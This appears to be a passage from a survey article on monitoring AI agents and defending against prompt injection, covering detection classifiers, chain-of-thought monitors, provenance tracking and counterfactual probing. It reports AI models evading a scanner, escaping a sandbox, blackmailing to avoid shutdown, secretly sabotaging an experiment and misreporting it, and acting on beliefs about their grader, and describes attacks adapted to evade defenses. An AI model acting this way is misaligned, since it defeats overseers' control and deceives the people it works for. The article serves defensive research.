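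With the usual training, the classifier flagged most of the harmless cases. Matched training removed most of these false alarms, but the classifier then missed many more plain-text attacks in new applications.

Results were better with a stricter threshold, which Kale and Vishwanath set to flag 1 percent of normal tool results in the applications used for training. Of the attacks that had fooled the agent, the retrained classifier caught 95 percent in familiar applications and 82 percent in new ones, compared with 79 and 80 percent for the original. These rates come from a single benchmark, and the attackers did not try to evade the classifier.

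*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar warning about agents that look at a computer screen. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 on attacks that put text on the screen, but only 0.705 and 0.771 on attacks delivered in two other ways. The high score may reflect surface cues, such as the amount of text on the screen. The test set contained only 20 runs.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would detect only whether an agent had read a planted instruction, not whether it had adopted a new goal. In Kale and Vishwanath's data, agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30 percent of runs with the formatted attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the change in activations was about as large when the model ignored the instruction as when it obeyed.

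When their classifier detected an attack, Dong and colleagues inserted a short caution at the start of the agent's reasoning. This cut the success rate of attacks on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 34.6 percent to zero. But a misaligned agent may misbehave without reading any planted text, and then a classifier like this has nothing to detect.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and report whether the agent is planning to cheat or deceive someone.

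OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors given this reasoning with monitors given only actions and final outputs, across 24 environments. In some, the experimenters planted a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the agent. In others, they asked the monitor to predict whether the agent had cheated, which they could verify independently.

OpenAI scored monitors by G-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases not flagged. A monitor that catches 90 percent of bad cases and flags 10 percent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero.

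In almost every environment, the monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better, and they did better still when the agent reasoned at greater length. Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy," also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning about the question and not just its answer. In one test, on whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, the reasoning revealed very little.

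The method should work best when the agent has to reason in order to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the requirement that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the written text, in a form the monitor can read. OpenAI's long-running model met this requirement when it split the token, because it wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. Sending an email to a different address takes much less planning, so an agent might do it without writing anything revealing.

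A model's written reasoning may also fail to show the real cause of an action. The model can do part of its reasoning in its activations or write text that a monitor can't follow. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Training a model against a monitor can make its written reasoning less informative.

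OpenAI found that two of its large training runs did not make its models' reasoning noticeably harder to monitor, but warned that longer runs might. Those results are a year old and cover models such as GPT-5 Thinking, so they are weak evidence about the models companies use now.

### When the task is vague

A monitor can't judge whether an agent has left its task if nobody has defined the task clearly. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives two easy cases. An agent fixing a login bug is still doing its job if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. Many real cases fall in between, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that researchers have no settled criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation.

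An agent also answers to more than one party. In the Microsoft report *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) point out that an agent can follow its user's instructions and still violate the intentions of its developer or the organization that runs it.

Instructions from different sources can conflict. OpenAI's long-running model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. A monitor that knew only the benchmark's rules might have accepted the submission as part of the task.

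Some apparent drift is a reaction to unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini often failed to sell all the unwanted stocks until they told it explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including the money in stocks it already held. After that, it consistently followed the assigned goal. Clear instructions therefore make the agent more reliable and give the monitor something definite to check.

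### When the goal never changes

An agent whose goal was wrong from the start doesn't drift, so a monitor that looks for a change in its behavior finds none. A monitor that compares the agent's trace with its assigned task can still catch it.

But an agent can also do harm while pursuing exactly the task it was given. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan. The article places the Hugging Face intrusion in the same category, since OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on a test and they broke into another company to get the answers. A monitor that checked only whether the agents were still working on the test could have detected no change of goal.

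Judging by the game-building tests, this is the more common failure. The judges rated 96.1 percent of Kimi K3's work as faithful to the task when they counted violations of rules about how to do the work, and 99.3 percent when they ignored those violations. Broken rules therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the model's lapses. To catch these violations, a monitor needs information about both the agent's task and the rules for how to do it.

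## The view that each tool call should be traced to its source

Even a monitor given the task and the rules can fail to distinguish a good tool call from a bad one, because the two can be identical. Suppose a manager tells an expenses agent to reimburse Priya $84 for a train ticket and file the receipt she emailed. The agent reads the email, looks Priya up in the staff directory, pays $84 to account 7731 and files the receipt.

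If Priya has just changed banks, the directory may list 7731 as her new account. But it may still list her old account, 2046, and the agent may have taken 7731 from white text in the receipt, where an attacker planted an instruction to use a different account. The log of tool calls is the same in both cases, but a record of where each detail came from is not:

| Log of tool calls, both runs | Sources in the honest run | Sources in the hijacked run |
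|---|---|---|
| Read Priya's email | Text: outside sender, untrusted | Text: outside sender, untrusted |
| Look up Priya in the directory | Account 7731: directory, trusted | Account 2046: directory, trusted |
| Pay $84 to account 7731 | Amount: manager, trusted. Account: directory, trusted | Amount: manager, trusted. Account: email, untrusted |
| File the receipt | Receipt: email, untrusted | Receipt: email, untrusted |

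For a baseline built on this log, the total variation distance between the two runs is zero.

Tool-call provenance is a record of which instruction and data led to a call. The argument for keeping one is that nobody can work out the cause from the call alone, so the company has to record it while the agent works. Chu attributes every tool-layer attack in the survey to one cause, "principal trust inversion," in which an agent gives outside content the authority of the people it works for. If that is right, a record of sources should help against all of these attacks.

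### How labels reach a tool call

Provenance systems often use taint tracking, which labels data and passes the labels on to anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives data a trust label, either "trusted" or "untrusted," and a secrecy label, which can list the people who may read the data.

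When an agent combines data, the result's labels include the restrictions on every input. One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a bank record, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a receipt, only Ben and Chloe may read a report that draws on both.

The labels reach a tool call in three steps:

1. A tool returns data, and the system labels it by source. In the expenses example, the directory is trusted and the email is not.
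2. The model reads the data and proposes a call. The call and its arguments inherit the labels of whatever the model used.
3. A policy compares those labels with what the tool requires, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

A trust policy allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. It would allow the honest payment to Priya and block the hijacked one. A secrecy policy allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. It would have stopped the refund agent from sending 400 customers' details to one customer, but still allowed the monthly report to go to the auditor. A secrecy policy limits the data an attacker can get through a prompt injection, but it can't prevent the injection itself.

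The table above assumes that the system can trace the account number to its source. With an ordinary agent it can't, because the model reads the request, the email and the directory entry as one continuous text, and its output doesn't show which part it used. The safe assumption is that it used everything, so once the agent has read the email, the system treats all its later calls as untrusted and the policy blocks both payments. When Costa and colleagues applied labels and policies to an ordinary agent in this way, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent.

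### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

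For Priya's ticket, the program would fetch the email, look up her account in the directory, pay $84 to that account and file the receipt. The planning model writes the whole program before any part of the system opens the email, so the white text can't change where the money goes.

If the manager hadn't stated the amount, the program would have to use the quarantined model to find it in the email. The white text could then change $84 to $8,400. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This rule would stop the $8,400 payment, but also the legitimate one for $84.

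CaMeL's guarantee is therefore fairly narrow. Outside data can't add an action that the program doesn't contain, but it can influence which branch of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can work within that limit when an agent operates a computer screen. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, the attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it.

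The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, along with a set of planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. Reports of how many tasks it completes vary widely, however. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 percent. The rerun connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter, which may explain part of the difference.

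CaMeL seems to reduce the success rate of stronger models less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent directs four others. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to handle outputs it never sees.

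Planning ahead is harder on a desktop, where the program has to allow for every window that might appear. Foerster and colleagues report that their desktop programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Even so, the strongest models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance.

An advantage of a complete program is that software can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, tests the program against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that an agent may not disconnect a computer from the network until the incident response team approves. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how, and the model can try again before the agent has done anything.

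### FIDES: hiding data during the run

FIDES lets the planning model choose one action at a time, so each choice can depend on earlier results. When a tool returns data with a stricter trust label than anything the model has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but then everything it does afterward counts as untrusted.

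Sometimes the model must learn something from untrusted data before it can choose its next step. In these cases, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no." If the question is whether an email asks for a meeting, an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it. A company can decide that an answer this limited is safe enough to act on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. An ordinary agent with no policies fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 without policies and none with them. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach.) These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

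| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The perfect security score is partly due to the labeling, which treated a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no list of the fields that attackers will use, and if it wrongly marks one as trusted, the policy will let the attack through.

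FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A policy based only on where text came from can't distinguish an honest bill from a planted instruction. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time.

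A person can approve the tasks that the policy would otherwise block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. But a user who vouches for an email without noticing the white text also marks the attacker's instruction as trusted.

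### Checking what the user authorized

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance with a permission check. Just before each tool call, the system looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. It also compares the call's effects with a list of permissions derived only from the user's request. For the expenses agent, this list might allow one payment of $84 to Priya and nothing else.

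Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It lowered task completion by at most three percentage points, much less than CaMeL or FIDES did. However, the version they tested can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the user's request authorized the call, so their full mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that version.

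Tests that switched off parts of the system, using 1,167 paired cases, also showed that most of the security came from checking the call's effects against the user's permissions. This suggests that knowing what the user allowed can matter more than knowing where the data came from, which is a problem for the view that provenance is the key signal. The two checks overlap, though, because the permissions are reliable only if the system knows which text came from the user.

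Defenses that limit an agent's actions also seem to hold up better when attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses against planted instructions that a language model kept rewriting to get past them. A filter that had blocked every standard attack on one agent let 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeed. Most of the defenses that still gave real protection restrict what the agent can do. Attacks succeeded most often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained. Provenance policies tend to block this kind of request too.

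### Agents that instruct other agents

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted its summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

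Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps data labeled as it moves between agents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. Without any protection, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could not lower GPT-5.5's rate on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

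Investigators also need to know who started a chain of work. Suppose the expenses agent asks a payments agent to make the transfer. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which the log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap, where every agent in the chain has a valid identity but nothing connects the final action to the person who asked for it. It cites a survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

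Shared credentials make tool calls harder to trace. If twenty agents use the same key to reach the bank, the bank's log shows only the key. The company can compare the log's timestamps with its own, but this fails if two agents were making payments at the same moment. Giving each agent its own key solves that problem, but it doesn't show which person or agent gave the order.

*SARC* (2026) recommends that every entry in a trace identify who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, and under whose authority. The coordinating agent's trace must keep its subagents' entries in full, because a summary such as "the agent decided" does not show which agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some behavior emerges only when agents interact, so even a complete record may not reveal a single fault or culprit.

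*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep these records in one place. It extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how people and software produce data, to cover prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. An investigator can follow the resulting graph backward from a bad outcome or forward from a bad input.

The test case was a system for 3D-printing metal parts, in which an agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices. One mistake can therefore affect every later layer, and the graph lets an engineer trace a faulty layer back to the decision, the prompt and the sensor data behind it. The evaluation was preliminary and didn't measure how often this tracing finds the true cause.

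PROV-AGENT keeps records and doesn't block anything. It links each decision to the whole prompt, not to the part that influenced it. In the expenses example, the graph would connect the payment to the email and the directory entry in both runs, so an investigator would have to read the contents to notice the difference.

### Labels that spread too far

Because labels only get stricter, an agent that works long enough may end up treating almost everything as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. If each item an agent reads has an independent 10 percent chance of being untrusted, the chance that the first 20 are all trusted is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Once almost everything is labeled untrusted, the labels no longer separate good calls from bad ones.

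Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread among agents that never forget what they have read. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer intermediaries handled the data. Using more agents or giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them also reduced the spread. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

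*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9 percent. That could make many more tasks possible, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate, and attackers can look for the cases it gets wrong.

Tracing a tool call to its source is difficult because a model can use a source without copying it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that agents routinely paraphrase, summarize and translate what they read, and that untrusted text can affect which tool an agent chooses later. PACE searches for copies of secret data, including copies in several encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and data split into pieces. A company could instead rerun the agent without the suspicious text to see whether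 the call changes.

Tracing is even harder when time passes between the source and the tool call, as in Stellar Cyber's invoice example, where the payment comes three weeks after the false memory. A trust policy can block the payment if the agent's memory keeps the "untrusted" label, but if the agent loses the label when it saves the address, the address will look like something the company told it.

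Some leaks can't be traced by following labeled data. The guarantee Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES covers the direct movement of secret data, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program has a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Each request is harmless on its own, but anyone who can count them learns the number.

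### When no outsider is involved

A misaligned agent can do harm without any untrusted input. Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy, as do Kolluri and colleagues. In Gray Swan's test, the agent was asked to free up space and deleted a file that another team was using. If the request and the list of files were both trusted, a trust policy would have allowed the deletion.

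Some FIDES policies let an agent send secret data to someone outside the list of readers if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues reason that the disclosure is then probably intentional. That makes sense when the only threat is an outsider, but a misaligned agent may intend a disclosure that its user doesn't, and these policies could allow it.

An operator can remove the exception and enforce the secrecy policy in every case, or check each action against the user's permissions as PACE does. Both measures restrict the agent whatever its reasons, so they don't depend on finding a foreign input. They still require someone to set the right limits, since a request to "free up space" doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete.

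The provenance record can still help after the harm. If it shows that an email led to a payment, investigators can look for other agents that read the same email. If it shows no outside influence, they have reason to examine the model and its instructions, although the record could mislead them if it misses paraphrased text.

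## The view that agents should be tested with altered inputs

Counterfactual probing means rerunning an agent with one input changed to learn what its behavior depends on. It can show whether the white text in Priya's email caused the payment to account 7731, which the log of her reimbursement doesn't show. Suppose the company reruns the agent with a clean copy of the receipt in place of the email. If the agent still pays 7731, it didn't need the white text to choose that account, but if it now pays 2046, the white text caused the original payment to 7731.

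The comparison is between two runs of the same agent on the same job, so it requires no history of normal behavior and suits new and short-lived agents. It also requires no provenance labels. But it works only if the altered input is the only difference between the runs.

Some researchers use the method as a live check on a single tool call before the agent makes it. Others use it before deployment to learn what a model generally tries to achieve, which takes many runs.

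### MELON: hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reason that an honest tool call depends on what the user asked for, while a hijacked call depends mainly on the planted instruction. If the request disappears and the agent still makes the call, the call is suspect. The check works like this:

1. The agent reads a tool result and proposes its next call, which MELON holds.
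2. MELON gives a second copy of the model everything the tools have returned so far, but leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. A neutral prompt replaces the request: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. MELON adds any calls this masked copy proposes to a list that it keeps for the whole run.
4. It compares the real agent's call with every call on the list and stops the run if it finds a close match.

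When Priya's email contains only a receipt, the masked copy summarizes it and proposes no calls, so the payment goes ahead. When the email contains white text, the masked copy proposes a payment to 7731. The real agent's payment matches it, so MELON stops the run.

MELON keeps a list of the masked copy's calls because the two copies may follow the attacker's instructions at different times. The real agent may finish the user's task first, while the masked copy has no other task. MELON also waits for a match before stopping the agent, rather than stopping it whenever the masked copy makes a call, because agents don't follow many planted instructions.

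To compare two calls, MELON describes each in words and has another model turn the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the lists are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is above MELON's threshold of 0.8. A call represented by (5, 0) would score 0.6 against (3, 4). For emails, MELON compares the recipients and ignores the text, so rewording a message doesn't prevent a match.

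On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.06 to 0.24 percent. The success rate of the most effective kind fell from 51.03 to 0.95 percent. But because MELON stops the whole run when it detects an attack, the agent completed the user's task in only 33 percent of attacked runs, compared with 54 percent without MELON. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the two copies can run at the same time.

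MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks, or 9.28 percent. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks, which is fair if a stranger can edit the list. But MELON would block the job even if the user had written the list, much as FIDES blocked legitimate bills.

Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, about 73 percent achieved their goal through what the agent told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON could not detect these because it compares only tool calls.

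Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the similarity scores from many different neutral prompts. If harmless calls score μ on average and the cutoff is θ, the false alarm rate with n prompts is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With 100 prompts, an average of 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, the bound is exp(−8), or about one in 3,000. But the formula assumes that the scores are independent, and prompts that use the same model to read the same text are likely to fail together. Running 100 extra prompts at every step would also take a lot of computation.

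### Changing what the agent reads

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested MELON against attackers who knew how it worked and could try up to 200 versions of their planted text. In 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks' success rate rose from zero to 82 percent. An attacker might evade the check with an instruction that applies only to an agent handling a reimbursement. The masked copy isn't handling one, so the instruction wouldn't apply to it.

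AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text instead. A language model rewrites code-like structures as plain sentences, and commands as reports. For example, an order to pay account 7731 would become a statement that the email mentions paying that account. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's next step with the rewritten text. It keeps the agent's earlier actions the same so that small differences between the runs can't build up.

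Here, a tool call that the agent repeats in the rerun is reassuring, because the agent still makes it when instructions in outside text have less influence. If the rerun uses the same tool with different details, another language model checks whether the original call fits the request.

AttriGuard stopped every standard attack in He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. The researchers excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases, including those in which the user had handed control to outside text. When attackers adapted, AttriGuard let through 6.6 percent of attacks on Gemini and 9.8 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. Tasks took about three times as long as they did with no defense.

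*AgentSentry*, a system that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentSentry*, changes both the request and the outside text. It compares up to four versions of the agent's next step. For the hijacked reimbursement, they might look like this:

| | Email as received | Email with instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Pay 7731 | Pay 2046 |
| Neutral prompt | Pay 7731 | No payment |

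The top row shows that the planted text affects the agent's choice of account even when the agent has the manager's request. The bottom row confirms that the model would follow the instruction in the text without that request. When both rows change in this way, AgentSentry treats the call as hijacked. It also looks for trends over three steps, since an attacker may take control gradually.

AgentSentry then lets the agent continue with the cleaned email, so Priya still gets her money. On one set of office tasks under attack, agents completed 92 percent of the users' tasks with this repair, but only 55 percent when AgentSentry stopped the run.

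In AgentSentry's main test, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of three models. The 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate is zero to 0.39 percent for each model. AgentSentry intervened in 2.1 to 5.2 percent of harmless tasks, and those tasks took about twice as long as usual. It did worse on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In these attacks, the planted text took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or came from several sources.

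In a separate test with attacks designed to evade AgentSentry, two of 19 working attacks got through. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. If the white text says only that Priya's account number is 7731, it contains no instruction to remove.

### Removing one input at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, save time by checking only high-stakes actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. CausalArmor removes the user's request and each tool result in turn, and measures how much less likely the proposed call becomes:

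influence = log P(call given all inputs) − log P(call given all inputs except this one)

Suppose the model assigns the payment to 7731 a probability of 80 percent with all its inputs, 60 percent without the manager's request and 1 percent without the email. The request's influence is log(0.80 ÷ 0.60), or 0.29, and the email's is log(0.80 ÷ 0.01), or 4.38. CausalArmor also divides both by the length of the call, which doesn't affect their order. Because the email has more influence than the request, CausalArmor has a language model remove the email's instructions. It also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the email, then asks the agent to choose again.

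Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so CausalArmor calculates them with a small open model. In one shopping test, the attacker could read the conversation and plant text tailored to it. CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 percent and made harmless tasks take 38 percent longer.

A call can legitimately depend heavily on a tool result. If the honest agent finds 7731 only in the directory, removing the directory entry makes the payment almost impossible. Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually has more influence in harmless runs, but a case like this could trigger needless cleaning. Spreading an attack across several texts can hide it. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one changes little, so neither seems to matter.

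The designers of these methods report better results than their rivals do. The table shows averages across standard attacks on AgentDojo, with ranges where the tests covered several models. The rivals' figures come from He and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Attack success, designers' tests | Attack success, rivals' tests | False alarm rate, AgentSentry's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
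| MELON | 0.2% to 1.3% | 0.3% to 10.5% | 14.4% to 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 0.3% | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45.4% to 66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5% to 7.3% | 20.6% to 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | None | 2.1% to 5.2% |

The tests used different models, attacks and versions of AgentDojo, which may explain much of the disagreement. A false alarm is also more disruptive when MELON stops a job than when CausalArmor cleans a harmless text. Still, rivals reported higher attack success for all three methods they tested, so AgentSentry's results need an independent test too.

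All four methods look for outside text that has overridden the user's instructions. A misaligned agent may cause harm without any such text. The agent that deleted another team's file from the build cache was doing the job its user had given it, so a check for planted instructions would probably have found nothing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can learn what a model is trying to achieve by changing something that should affect its behavior only if it has a particular goal. One such goal is to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates a model's answers during training. A model with this goal acts the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

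Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about the grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a version and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

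The beliefs had to conflict because, in early trials with a single belief, models that learned from the documents what one party wanted tended to assume that other people wanted the same thing. For example, a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt that style to please its users.

In the main honesty test, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

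| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A company that observed this model only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would see it keep 91 percent of its promises, and a behavioral baseline would record that rate as normal.

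The early version broke its promise much less often after either kind of training than before, perhaps because all the training documents discussed honesty. That possibility is a reason to compare the two trained copies with each other and not with the original model.

A test with no moral content gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues taught models that the grader and another party preferred opposite coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference over that of users, leadership or European law more often. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

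The researchers also tried the method on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained it. On one choice of coding style, the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. This supports the method, because Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained the cheating model themselves.

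The evidence that training increased this tendency comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It doesn't show how the released o3 behaved, since the versions tested had no safety training. To use this method, a company also needs a way to train the model. If the beliefs make no difference to the model's behavior, the model may be indifferent to its grader, or the documents may have failed to instill the beliefs.

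### Tempting a model to misbehave

Other tests change the model's situation. In 2025 Anthropic put models in fictional dilemmas to see whether they would act against their operators (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In one scenario, a model that faced being shut down threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Anthropic found misaligned behavior in 16 major models, according to *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* (bdtechtalks). One of the two main triggers was a direct threat to the model's continued operation.

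Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, meaning none of them resorts to blackmail, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But a model can pass a well-known test and still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such situations. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts its posting rights, and the experiment is due to start that night. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that it had run normally. It admitted the change only after the project leader asked direct questions.

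Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once, and the other ten models never did. Many models interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, and both told the team.

The scenario gave the agent a grievance, broad access and an unguarded file, a combination that may be rare in real jobs. Lynch and colleagues also refined it mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found a situation that would trigger the behavior. They therefore warn against using the results to rank models.

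The same model can also act very differently across runs of the same scenario. In another test, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a notice that understated how much money the company had left. In one run, the agent sent the notice and later helped hide a suspicious payment to the founder. In a second, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later warned the company's lawyer and the investors.

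### How many runs a test needs

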